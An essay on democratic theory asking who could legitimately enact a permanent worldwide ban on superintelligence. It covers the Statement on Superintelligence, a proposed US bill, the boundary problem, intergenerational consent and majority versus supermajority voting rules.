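# The Democratic Mandate Needed for a Permanent Global Ban on Superintelligence

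## What would be banned, and what a mandate is

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence, a thirty-word public appeal, in October 2025. Its signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post from 22 October, reproduces the text. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) reported 32,214 signatures soon afterwards, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives over 133,000.

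Some politicians and campaigners want to ban superintelligence permanently and worldwide. Bills against it have reached the US Congress and, as Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the UK parliament. A permanent worldwide ban would bind governments that object to it and people who are not yet born, so it raises the question of who has the right to enact one. That question is separate from how dangerous the technology is and whether anyone could enforce a ban.

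### Conditional and permanent bans

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release by Hardin (2026), contains the full text of the Statement. The signatories want the prohibition on developing superintelligence "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and there must be "strong public buy-in".

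Both conditions apply to lifting the prohibition, and there are none for imposing it. The signatories do not specify who should impose it, by what vote, or with how much public support. Under the text, a government could impose the ban without consulting anyone, and would need the support of scientists and the public only to lift it.

Strictly, these conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because "not lifted before" leaves a government free to keep the ban after both are met. A later appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include trade unions and religious groups, repeats the two conditions with small changes. In the text that Stop the Race to Replace Humans published as *Say No To Reckless AI*, the prohibition holds "until" the conditions are met, which suggests that it then ends. Scientists also need to agree only that development "can" go safely, where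 the Statement has "will". Both wordings describe a conditional ban, one that people expect to lift when stated conditions hold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the Statement, said its proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would end once a new federal department has its full staff and has set clear rules. The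 ban has no end date and no stated condition for lifting it. A US statute cannot by itself ban anything worldwide, but this bill would commit the country to seek agreements that stop superintelligence anywhere.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who opposed the Statement, objected to the conditional version because it demanded proof of safety first, and he could not see how existing research could proceed under that condition. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply declared "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had imagined that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

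A reader of the same post objected that hardly any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would have met both conditions, so the ban might last more or less forever anyway. The historical claim is doubtful, since people soon accepted the mobile phone, but the worry has some merit. If nobody specifies who measures consensus and buy-in, a conditional ban could easily last as long as a permanent one. Still, people who sign for a conditional ban have accepted a prohibition that evidence can end, and it would be a stretch to count their signatures as support for one that stays whatever the evidence.

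The same care applies to the thing banned. The Statement's preamble concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, set a much lower bar: systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time the bill came out the bar had risen a little. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) likewise has "exceeds" and no "match". (The lawmakers also count as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it does on other tasks.)

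That verb could matter because a ban on systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks might reach products already on sale, while a ban on systems that outperform every human at nearly everything probably would not. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

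### What "permanent" can mean

In the weakest sense, a permanent law is one with no end date. The law against theft is permanent in this sense. It stands until a legislature repeals it by the same majority it needs for anything else. The summary by Sanders and Casar includes no expiry date for the ban, no condition for lifting it and no special rule on repeal, so based on the summary, their ban is permanent only in this sense.

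A permanent ban and a moratorium can differ less than the words suggest. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in March of that year, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI. According to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would last until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Like a permanent ban, it has no end date. A later Congress could end it with one ordinary statute that named it, and could do the same to a "permanent" ban.

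A stronger sense of "permanent" is entrenchment, where lawmakers make a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, usually by putting it in a constitution. Amending the US Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three quarters of the states, and repealing an amendment takes the same. Even so, an entrenched ban may not last if public opinion changes. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with another amendment in 1933.

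Lawmakers can also try to make a rule impossible to repeal. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or the division of the country into federal states. Even this protection lasts only as long as the constitution itself, which the people can replace.

These differences affect how much authority a ban needs. Rost, writing about whether an AI system could ever govern legitimately, points out that delegation to bodies such as central banks and regulators works because legislatures can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Something similar seems true of bans. Voters who authorize a ban without an end date leave later voters free to reconsider it, but if they authorize one that nobody can repeal, they deny all later voters a power they used themselves. A ban that cannot be repealed therefore seems to need a stronger mandate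 than one that can.

### Support, consent, mandate, validity, legitimacy

Arguments about who may ban superintelligence tend to slide between five ideas that can each turn up alone.

Public support describes people's opinions. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. In giving that opinion, respondents did not agree to obey anyone, authorize an official or pass a law. There was also no decision that could be called legitimate, because nobody had made one yet.

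Consent is a person's own agreement to be bound. If twenty engineers promise to obey a committee, and the committee then declares superintelligence forbidden worldwide, the engineers have consented. But the public dislikes the idea, no electorate chose the committee, no court would enforce its declaration, and the committee has no right to command the other eight billion people.

A mandate is authorization to take a particular decision, given through a recognized procedure by those entitled to give it. Suppose a country votes by referendum for a ban under which the police may imprison suspected developers without trial. The government then has a mandate, even if public opinion turns against the ban before a bill is drafted, the losing side never consented, parliament has passed nothing, and many people would deny that any vote can give a government the right to imprison people without trial.

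Legal validity depends on a legal system's own rules. If an absolute monarch signs a decree against superintelligence while nearly the whole country objects, the decree is still law there. It lacks support, consent and a mandate, and most theorists would say it also lacks legitimacy. Thomas Hobbes is an exception, because he holds that protecting the subjects is enough to make a sovereign legitimate.

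Legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, is the hardest of the five to find without the others. A doctor who is a passenger on a stranded ferry might order everyone to stay in their cabins during an outbreak. Nobody elected her or agreed to obey her, no law gives her the position, and the passengers resent the order. She may still have authority over them according to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account. His test is whether people would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them (here, reasons not to infect each other) by following the order than by relying on their own judgement. A follower of John Locke, who based political authority on consent, would say she is only giving good advice. Whether she has legitimacy therefore depends on the theory used, and the same will be true of most claims that a ban is or isn't legitimate.

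A mandate is the narrowest of these ideas because it covers only one decision. Voters who authorize a ten-year pause have not authorized a permanent ban, and a vote for a ban at home does not obviously authorize the government to impose it abroad. Unlike support, a mandate requires a procedure. Once that procedure is complete, the mandate can bind even people who voted against the decision, so it is less demanding than consent.

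### Where legitimacy comes from

The ferry example uses "legitimacy" in the normative sense, in which the doctor has or lacks the right to give orders regardless of what the passengers believe. Sociologists often use the word to describe what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of its rules. A survey can measure this sociological legitimacy but can't establish the normative kind, although on several theories people's beliefs are part of the evidence for it.

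David Beetham, a political theorist, took a position between the two. He argued that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. Suppose citizens think that only an elected body may ban a technology, and they wrongly believe that the council behind the ban was elected. Weber would count the ban as legitimate, but Beetham would not.

Legitimacy in the normative sense is also distinct from being right. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and yet unjust, and something similar applies to single decisions. A person can consistently think that a ban on superintelligence is a mistake and that the body that enacted it had the right to do so. It is also consistent to support the ban but think that the body had no right to enact it, and people who are sure of the danger may be more likely to overlook this possibility.

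Political scientists have a more practical way of dividing up legitimacy for institutions above the level of the state. They developed it for the European Union, which makes binding rules for people who do not think of themselves as one nation. In 1999 Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on how far people participate in the process that leads to a law, from output legitimacy, which depends on how well the law solves the problem. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, matched these to Abraham Lincoln's formula, with input as government by and of the people and output as government for them. She then added throughput, the process in between, which is judged by whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for what they do, let citizens see the information and listen to organized groups.

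The categories sometimes overlap. A campaign group that testifies at a hearing might count as input or throughput, as Schmidt concedes. Good procedure is indispensable, as Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, but it cannot replace participation or results.

Scharpf thought that the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, because Europeans lack the shared identity that makes a minority feel bound by a majority vote. Humanity presumably has less of that identity than Europe does, so a worldwide ban would seem to need output legitimacy even more. But the results of a ban on superintelligence are hard to demonstrate, because if it succeeds, nothing happens, which is also what people who thought the danger imaginary predicted.

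### A worked case

Suppose 130 governments, representing 70% of humanity, adopt a treaty that bans superintelligence. The treaty has no end date and no condition for lifting the ban, and the governments intend it to apply to the whole world. In worldwide polls, 60% of respondents favour the ban. One state with a leading AI industry does not join.

The 70% are people whose government joined, and the 60% are people who say they like the ban. If the polls are accurate, all we can infer from the case is that between 30% and 60% of humanity is in both groups.

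The relevant figure for sociological legitimacy is the share of people, inside and outside the 130 countries, who think these governments have the right to impose the ban. That figure is missing. The 60% is at best a rough proxy, since a person can welcome a ban and still think foreign governments had no right to decide it, or dislike it and still feel bound by it. For normative legitimacy, the relevant facts depend on the theory. A Lockean would ask who has consented, and so would consider the outside state's refusal and whether citizens of the 130 countries ever agreed to be bound in this way. Raz's test is whether people everywhere would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying the ban than by judging for themselves.

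Input concerns how many of the 130 governments won a free election, whether their parliaments or voters approved the treaty, and how much say the 30% of humanity they don't speak for had. Throughput concerns how the treaty is negotiated and run, including whether the negotiators published their drafts and heard from opponents, and whether anyone can hold to account the officials who decide if a system counts as superintelligence. Output concerns whether the ban prevents superintelligence and what people forgo in medicine or science because of it. The state outside the treaty matters for input because its population had no part in the decision, and for output because somebody may build superintelligence there anyway.

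## Whose consent counts: citizens, foreigners and people not yet born

The 130 governments in that example represented 70% of humanity. Whether the other 30% should have had a vote depends on who belongs to the constituency, the people whose votes or consent the decision requires. Political theorists disagree about how to define it, and a vote cannot settle this because someone would first have to decide who could take part.

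### The boundary problem

Before people can vote on who may vote, somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. If that decision is also put to a vote, the same question comes up again, and so on until somebody decides without one. Theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who gave it its best-known statement in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. Democracy is a method for making group decisions, so the group has to exist before anyone can use it.

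Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a treaty on the future of Northern Ireland, which could be put to voters in Northern Ireland, in the whole United Kingdom, or in the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and a nationalist can both sincerely support democracy and still disagree about who should vote. A ban on superintelligence invites the same dispute, because each side has reason to prefer the electorate it expects to vote its way.

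One response, held by the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is to let every society define its own people. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) recounts Robert Dahl's objection that late eighteenth-century Britain would then arguably count as a democracy, though only one adult in twenty could vote. Song and Arrhenius both think Whelan's circle is a problem only for those who treat democracy purely as a procedure. Anyone who wants democracy for a reason, such as the equal moral worth of persons, can ask what that reason implies about who should vote. That seems right, but different reasons for wanting democracy support giving the vote to different people.

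### Everyone the ban affects

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Arrhenius illustrates its appeal with a hypothetical referendum on where the US government should resume atmospheric nuclear tests. Fallout from tests in Nevada would harm only Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from tests beside the Mexican border only to Mexicans. US voters choose the border. If existing borders determine who can vote, there is nothing undemocratic about this choice, even though the Mexicans it harms had no vote.

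The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle much further in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To escape this circle, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give a vote to practically everybody on earth.

Whelan and Dahl both worried that the all-affected principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle can serve as an ideal for comparing procedures even if nobody could use it to compile a list of voters. The worry hardly arises for superintelligence, because the electorate would be the world's adult population whichever side is right about the technology. If it is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, building it threatens everyone, and if it is as useful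 as opponents believe, banning it would deprive nearly everyone of some benefit.

It is less clear why having an interest at stake should entitle someone to a vote. Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee give their interests due consideration. By that standard, a state considering a ban should fairly weigh what foreigners would lose, and perhaps give them a hearing, but it does not owe them a vote.

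Some of the people a ban would harm are ill. Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her in about two years, and she hopes that superintelligence would find a cure. A ban would still allow narrower AI to look for one, so she would lose only the extra chance that superintelligence would have given her. Her case differs from a job candidate's because a hiring committee has a standard of merit to apply, and a candidate's vote would corrupt it. Lawmakers considering a ban have to weigh her interests against other people's, with no agreed way to compare them. In decisions of that kind, we usually let people speak and vote for themselves. Her vote might not change the outcome, though, since Miller observes that a minority can gain the vote and still lose.

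### Everyone the ban binds

Under the narrower all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it. Ludvig Beckman distinguishes being legally bound by a law from living under institutions that can enforce it, while Arash Abizadeh emphasizes coercion. The usual justification for the principle is personal autonomy, since people who must obey a government risk being dominated by it and a vote gives them some protection.

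The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would bind people in the United States. The all-subjected principle therefore gives a say to US residents, including, as Song notes, long-term residents who are not citizens. A patient in Kenya gets no say, even if she would lose the same cure as a patient in Ohio because of the bill. Arrhenius similarly objects to the "legally bound" reading because Swedish law on nuclear plants does not bind the Danes, although Copenhagen is just across the water from the plants.

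Goodin thinks the all-subjected principle, that everyone bound by a law should have a vote on it, also applies to foreigners. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he notes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism anywhere in the world. By this reasoning, if a US ban threatened to prosecute developers in every country, people everywhere should have a vote on it.

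Miller replies that subjection gives people a claim to vote when it actually shapes their lives by opening some options and closing others, and that a hypothetical prosecution does not count. Few people outside the United States even know that they could face charges there.

Applied to a single law banning superintelligence, this would oddly give the vote only to the people who lose an option under the ban, perhaps a few thousand researchers, executives and investors. Miller can avoid this conclusion because he is considering people who live under many laws made by the same state. But a worldwide ban would be one law with no world state behind it, and if the principle applies only to people who share a government, we cannot use it to decide who should vote on the ban.

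### Bounded peoples

Miller thinks theorists should consider three variables: the constituency (who decides), the domain (where and to whom a decision applies) and the scope (which issues the body may decide). He thinks they go wrong by asking only about the first. Ideally, a group decides matters that are properly its own, for the area that it alone inhabits. When the three do not match, changing any of them can help.

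In the case of the 130 governments, the domain is the whole world and the constituency is 70% of it. This mismatch could be fixed by finding a way for the other 30% to take part, or by confining the ban to the 130 countries. The second option seems closer to Miller's own view, since he wants states to replace most laws that apply abroad with reciprocal arrangements. He allows an exception for self-defence, such as warding off an imminent terrorist attack. Supporters of a ban would say the exception covers superintelligence, because one laboratory abroad could endanger everybody. Opponents would deny that the danger is imminent, or that it exists. So even under a theory that starts from separate peoples, we can't decide how far a ban may reach without first judging the risk.

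Miller and Song defend bounded electorates, usually states, because they think democracy needs political equality and solidarity, which means that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. Song argues that without solidarity, citizens have little reason to listen to opponents or moderate their demands. She also rejects a world state with a single global electorate.

This is a good argument against governing the world by majority vote. It is weaker against a single worldwide vote on one question, because that would not require strangers to run schools or hospitals together. Goodin suggests something similar, that foreigners could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federations leave some matters to the central government and others to their members. But the losers of a worldwide vote would still have to accept the result, and the woman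 with two years to live may see no reason to do so when the voters who outnumbered her owe her nothing.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Giving her a vote of the same weight as everyone else's may also seem unfair, since she has more to lose than most. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes giving people power in proportion to their stakes in a decision, and none to people with no stake. Equal votes are then appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as they often are in a general election. One argument for the proposal is autonomy, since people control more of their own lives when they have the most say in the decisions that affect them most. Another is that a majority with little at stake should not impose heavy losses on a minority. In an ordinary vote, a 40% minority with high stakes loses unless enough of the indifferent majority stay at home.

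Their rule for voting between two options weights each person's vote by the size of the difference between how well that person's interests would fare under one option and under the other. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the greater sum of interests wins. The rule can favour the worst off by applying a concave function to each person's interests before taking the difference, so that a gain counts for more when the person starts with less. Officials need to know how much each person has at stake but not which option the person prefers, because the vote shows that.

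A hypothetical world has 1,000 voters in two countries. North, which has all the AI companies, has 200 voters, and 90 of them favour a permanent worldwide ban. South has 800 voters, and 520 of them favour it. Ten voters in North build AI systems that the ban would stop, and two of them favour it. Across both countries, 150 voters have a fatal illness, and 30 of them favour the ban.

Suppose votes are weighted by the expected years of life each voter has at stake, and that a healthy voter has 40 years to live and a sick voter has two. If superintelligence doesn't kill everyone first, it gives the sick voter a 20% chance of a cure worth 30 more years and gives the healthy voter nothing. If the risk that it kills everyone is 10%, the healthy voter stands to lose 4 years (10% of 40). The sick voter stands to gain 5.4 years (0.9 × 0.2 × 30) and lose 0.2, a net gain of 5.2. If the risk is 1%, the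 healthy voter's stake falls to 0.4 years and the sick voter's rises to 5.92, nearly fifteen times as much.

| Constituency | Share for the ban |
|---|---|
| Voters of North | 45% |
| All voters, one vote each | 61% |
| People whose work the ban would stop | 20% |
| All voters, weighted by stakes, 10% risk | 59% |
| All voters, weighted by stakes, 1% risk | 33% |

Voters' views stay the same throughout the table. A vote held only in North would reject the ban, while a worldwide vote with one vote per person would pass it. If votes are weighted, the result depends on the level of risk that officials enter into the calculation, which is what supporters and opponents of the ban disagree about. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are content for people with different, reasonably informed beliefs to vote on those beliefs. But the weights require a single risk figure, and whoever chose it could decide the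 result.

A different scheme gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they please. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, attributes it to Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. The sick could use most of their voting power on the ban, and no official would have to estimate the risk. However, healthy voters who fear for their lives could do the same. The scheme also suits a permanent decision badly because it lets people save votes for later, and there may be no later vote on the ban.

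### The argument from the unborn

All these electorates consist of people who are alive. A permanent ban would also apply to people born long after the vote, and there is a simple argument that it has no authority over them:

1. A decision may bind only people who had a part in making it.
2. People born after the decision have no part in making it.
3. A permanent ban is meant to bind them.
4. So a permanent ban has no authority over them.

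The second premise is less certain than it looks, because it depends on what counts as having a part in the decision. If later people can repeal the ban and choose to keep it, they have arguably had a part in deciding on it. The argument is therefore stronger against a ban that nobody may repeal than against one that merely has no end date. Thomas Jefferson thought it succeeds even against laws that later people can repeal.

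In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He started from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its fruits but do not own it. Sloan writes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that much of this was commonplace at the time.

Jefferson then tried to work out how long a generation may bind the nation. He first imagined people who are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he calculated how long after a decision most of the adults alive at the time would be dead. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths to model a society with that many births a year. It has 617,703 people, of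 whom 348,417 are over 21, and half of those adults die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law expires after that time, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right."

With modern lifespans, the same method would give about 30 to 40 years. By then, if the population has stayed the same size, half of all adults will have come of age after the decision. But someone who turns 21 the day after the vote has no part in it either, and Jefferson would still hold her to the law for 19 years. So even he doesn't accept the first premise as it stands, since he lets a majority bind newcomers until that majority is dead.

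James Madison, then in Congress, pressed this point in his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. If silence can never count as assent, he argued, each new adult would have to agree expressly to majority rule, or society would have to re-enact every law unanimously whenever new members joined. He preferred to infer tacit assent to established laws wherever people do not positively dissent. He also feared that if property law lapsed every 19 years, owners would struggle violently with those who wanted to redraw it, and property would lose value as the date approached.

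Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He wrote that the power of repeal would be equivalent to an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery corrupts them. Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion, adopted in 1983, lasted until a referendum in 2018, when no one under 53 had been old enough to vote on its adoption. A ban on superintelligence could meet the same obstacles. The case for repeal would also be harder to make, because fewer people would know how to build the technology or judge its safety. That is a reason to consider regular renewal votes, though they carry risks too.

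Thomas Paine, who is often placed beside Jefferson, attacked the claim that a parliament could put a matter beyond repeal. Edmund Burke had defended the English Parliament of 1689, which submitted itself and its posterity "for ever" to William and Mary and their heirs. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine called governing from beyond the grave the most insolent of tyrannies. But he also wrote that a law stays in force because people have not repealed it, and that their failure to repeal it passes for consent.

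On this point Madison and Paine seem to have a stronger argument than Jefferson. Silence is weak evidence of consent when people have a real chance to object, and no evidence when they can't change the law whatever they say. Jefferson's objection therefore defeats a ban that nobody can repeal, but not one that an ordinary majority can repeal. An entrenched ban, which takes more than an ordinary majority to repeal, needs more justification the harder repeal is.

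### Binding later people for their own good

Madison had another objection, which doesn't depend on consent: some debts benefit people who are not yet born. If a nation borrows to repel a conquest that would have harmed many later generations, it is fair for those generations to help pay. He wrote that the debts the living pass on must not exceed the benefits they provide. By this test, a permanent ban is fair to later people if the protection is worth more to them than the medicine and science they forgo. Supporters could say that a ban is exactly like the war debt. But a debt can end when someone pays it off, whereas a permanent ban would keep depriving people of medicine and science even after they stopped believing in the danger.

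The legal theorist Stephen Holmes gave a different defence of binding future generations in a 1988 essay on precommitment, the practice of limiting one's own later choices. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Holmes argued that constitutional limits can give later generations more freedom. If earlier generations have settled how elections work, later ones can use them to make decisions without first fighting over the procedure.

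A ban on superintelligence doesn't look like a rule of that kind, because it removes one choice and leaves the way decisions are made unchanged. But if a superintelligence might take control from humans or kill them, a ban protects every later choice, and Holmes's argument for it becomes stronger the greater that risk is.

Unlike Ulysses, who bound himself, people who adopt a permanent ban also bind others. Jon Elster, who popularized the comparison in political theory, later accepted that constitution-makers often bind others too. Ulysses also told his crew to untie him once the ship was past the Sirens, so he chose a conditional ban rather than a permanent one.

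### Whether the argument proves too much

If a law were illegitimate whenever it bound people born after it passed, laws against theft would be illegitimate too. The objection fails against those laws because later generations can repeal them, and it fails against a repealable ban for the same reason.

People who are not yet born also have no part in the decision to build superintelligence, which could shape their lives far more than a ban would. An opponent of the ban might answer that the first premise is about being bound, and that a company which builds something does not legislate for anybody. That is correct, but it makes the premise less appealing, because anyone who cares whether later people have a say over their own lives should presumably care about a machine that might deprive them of it. Yet if the premise covers everything that affects later people, it rules out both building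 and banning superintelligence, along with most large public decisions.

Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. A familiar argument for such claims is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it eventually changes which people exist, and those people cannot complain that another policy would have left them better off. Even if Tännsjö is right, the all-subjected principle still includes distant generations if the law binds them, whether or not they would have existed without it.

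It seems more useful to ask which choice later people could undo. They could lift a repealable ban, though they may have lost time and knowledge. Nobody could reverse the building of a superintelligence that takes control or kills everyone. If the danger is real, respect for later people's choices therefore favours a repealable ban over building superintelligence, but it does not support a ban they could never lift. For the woman with two years to live, however, a ban is irreversible even if parliament repeals it in the third year. Supporters who say that a ban keeps options open should add that it does so only for people who live long enough to see it repealed.

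### Who could speak for later people

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and that trustees should hold the share of power belonging to people who cannot represent themselves. In principle, this includes people not yet born. At about 130 million births a year, people born in the next 65 years would outnumber the eight billion alive now. If each had an equal stake in the ban, their trustees would hold more than half of the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the electorate as a whole represent future generations, rather than separate trustees. They think any other arrangement would insult voters by assuming that they don't care about the future, and might lead them to stop caring.

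Other theorists want someone to have a specific duty to later people. One proposal reserves seats in parliament for members who represent them, but somebody has to choose those members. Supporters of a ban would pick people who worry about extinction, while opponents would pick people who worry about the cures a ban would lose. The unborn cannot say which they prefer, so the boundary problem recurs over who should represent them instead of who should vote.

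A commissioner for future generations has less power, so the problem is milder. Wales's commissioner can examine what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot block their decisions. Hungary's parliament elected one in 2008 but had merged the office into the general ombudsman's by 2012. Commissioners can put neglected interests on the record, but people alive today decide whether they stay in office.

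Kristian Skagen Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, proposed in 2009 that a third of legislators should be able to delay a bill until after the next election if they believe it could seriously harm future people. The proposal is attractive because it gives voters time to think, and nobody has to decide beforehand what future people want. For superintelligence, however, it has a serious gap, because it delays only new laws, and companies don't need a new law to build a system that no existing law forbids. Legislators who feared losing possible cures could delay a ban for years, but those who feared extinction could not use the rule to delay development. To treat both fears alike, the rule would also have to let a minority delay development, which would be a temporary ban with the support of only a third of legislators.

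The unborn cannot instruct, question or dismiss any of these proxies, so the proxies are closer to guardians than to elected representatives. A guardian can agree to an operation that a child needs, but cannot give the consent of the adult the child will become. A proxy can likewise make lawmakers hear a case, answer it in public and perhaps wait. This can satisfy Miller's demand for due consideration, but it doesn't give lawmakers a mandate from people who do not exist yet.

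A proxy's approval therefore can't justify taking away unborn people's power to repeal a ban either. Even a unanimous worldwide vote of the living might not justify it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, holds that an ideal world need not limit who may vote, but that the logic of democracy would still limit what they may vote about. One such limit could plausibly be on votes that close a question to every later electorate.

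## How large a majority is needed, and what happens without one

Even if everyone agreed on who should vote on a ban, they would still need a rule for turning the votes into a decision. Under simple majority, a ban passes if more people vote for it than against it. People often ask for more than that, such as 60% or two thirds, when a decision is important or hard to undo. But with a higher threshold, both sides can fall short, and one of them still gets its way.

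### The case for simple majority

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them, and for a vote on a ban they come to this:

1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
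2. Anonymity: it makes no difference who casts which vote. If a Kenyan and an American swap ballots, the result stays the same.
3. Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike. If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards the ban and nobody moves away from it, the result cannot move away from the ban, and a tie becomes a win for the ban.

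The proof can be sketched with 100 voters. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the voters split 50–50 and then all switch sides, the totals don't change, so the result can't change either. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for either side breaks the tie in its favor and further votes for that side can't undo this, so a side with at least 51 votes always wins.

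Every other rule breaks at least one of the conditions. Weighting votes by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, breaks anonymity. Requiring 60% for a ban, with no ban as the default, breaks neutrality. May did not prove that a voting rule ought to meet his conditions, but anyone who prefers another rule has to explain why breaking one of them is worthwhile.

The political scientist Douglas Rae made another argument for simple majority in 1969, based on self-interest. He considered a committee member who has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the committee will vote on. She wants to lose as rarely as possible, where losing means supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority gives her the lowest chance of losing if she cannot foresee anyone's preferences and members vote independently.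 In a committee of five whose members are equally likely to vote either way, she loses 31% of the time under simple majority, 38% if a motion needs four votes, and 47% if it needs all five.

People voting on a ban are in a different position, since many already know whether they fear superintelligence or hope for a cure from it. The result also assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that losing is equally bad for everyone. To drop that assumption, suppose an unwanted ban harms each opponent by an amount *a*, and going without a ban harms each supporter by an amount *b*. If a share *s* of voters wants the ban, passing it does less harm than rejecting it when *sb* is greater than (1 − *s*)*a*, that is, when *s* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

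If an unwanted ban is as bad for a person as the lack of a wanted one, the threshold is one half. A threshold of 60% makes sense if the unwanted ban is 1.5 times as bad, and two thirds if it is twice as bad. If instead the lack of a wanted ban is twice as bad, because people might die without it, the ban should pass with just over a third of the vote. So high stakes alone are no reason to require a supermajority for a ban. Anyone who requires one because of the stakes has to think that banning by mistake is worse than permitting by mistake, which supporters of the ban deny.

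The assumption that people vote independently is doubtful too. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that when preferences are correlated, rules other than majority rule can be better for everyone. Opinions on superintelligence are probably correlated, because millions of people may read about the same accident in the same week. A 60% threshold gives some protection against a brief panic, though a second vote a year later would probably give more.

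### The case for a supermajority

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known argument for larger majorities in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person who chooses a voting rule by adding up two costs. The external cost is what she expects to suffer from decisions other people make against her wishes. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because she can then veto anything. The decision cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. It rises as more people have to agree, and rises steeply near unanimity because each person whose vote is indispensable can demand something in return for it.

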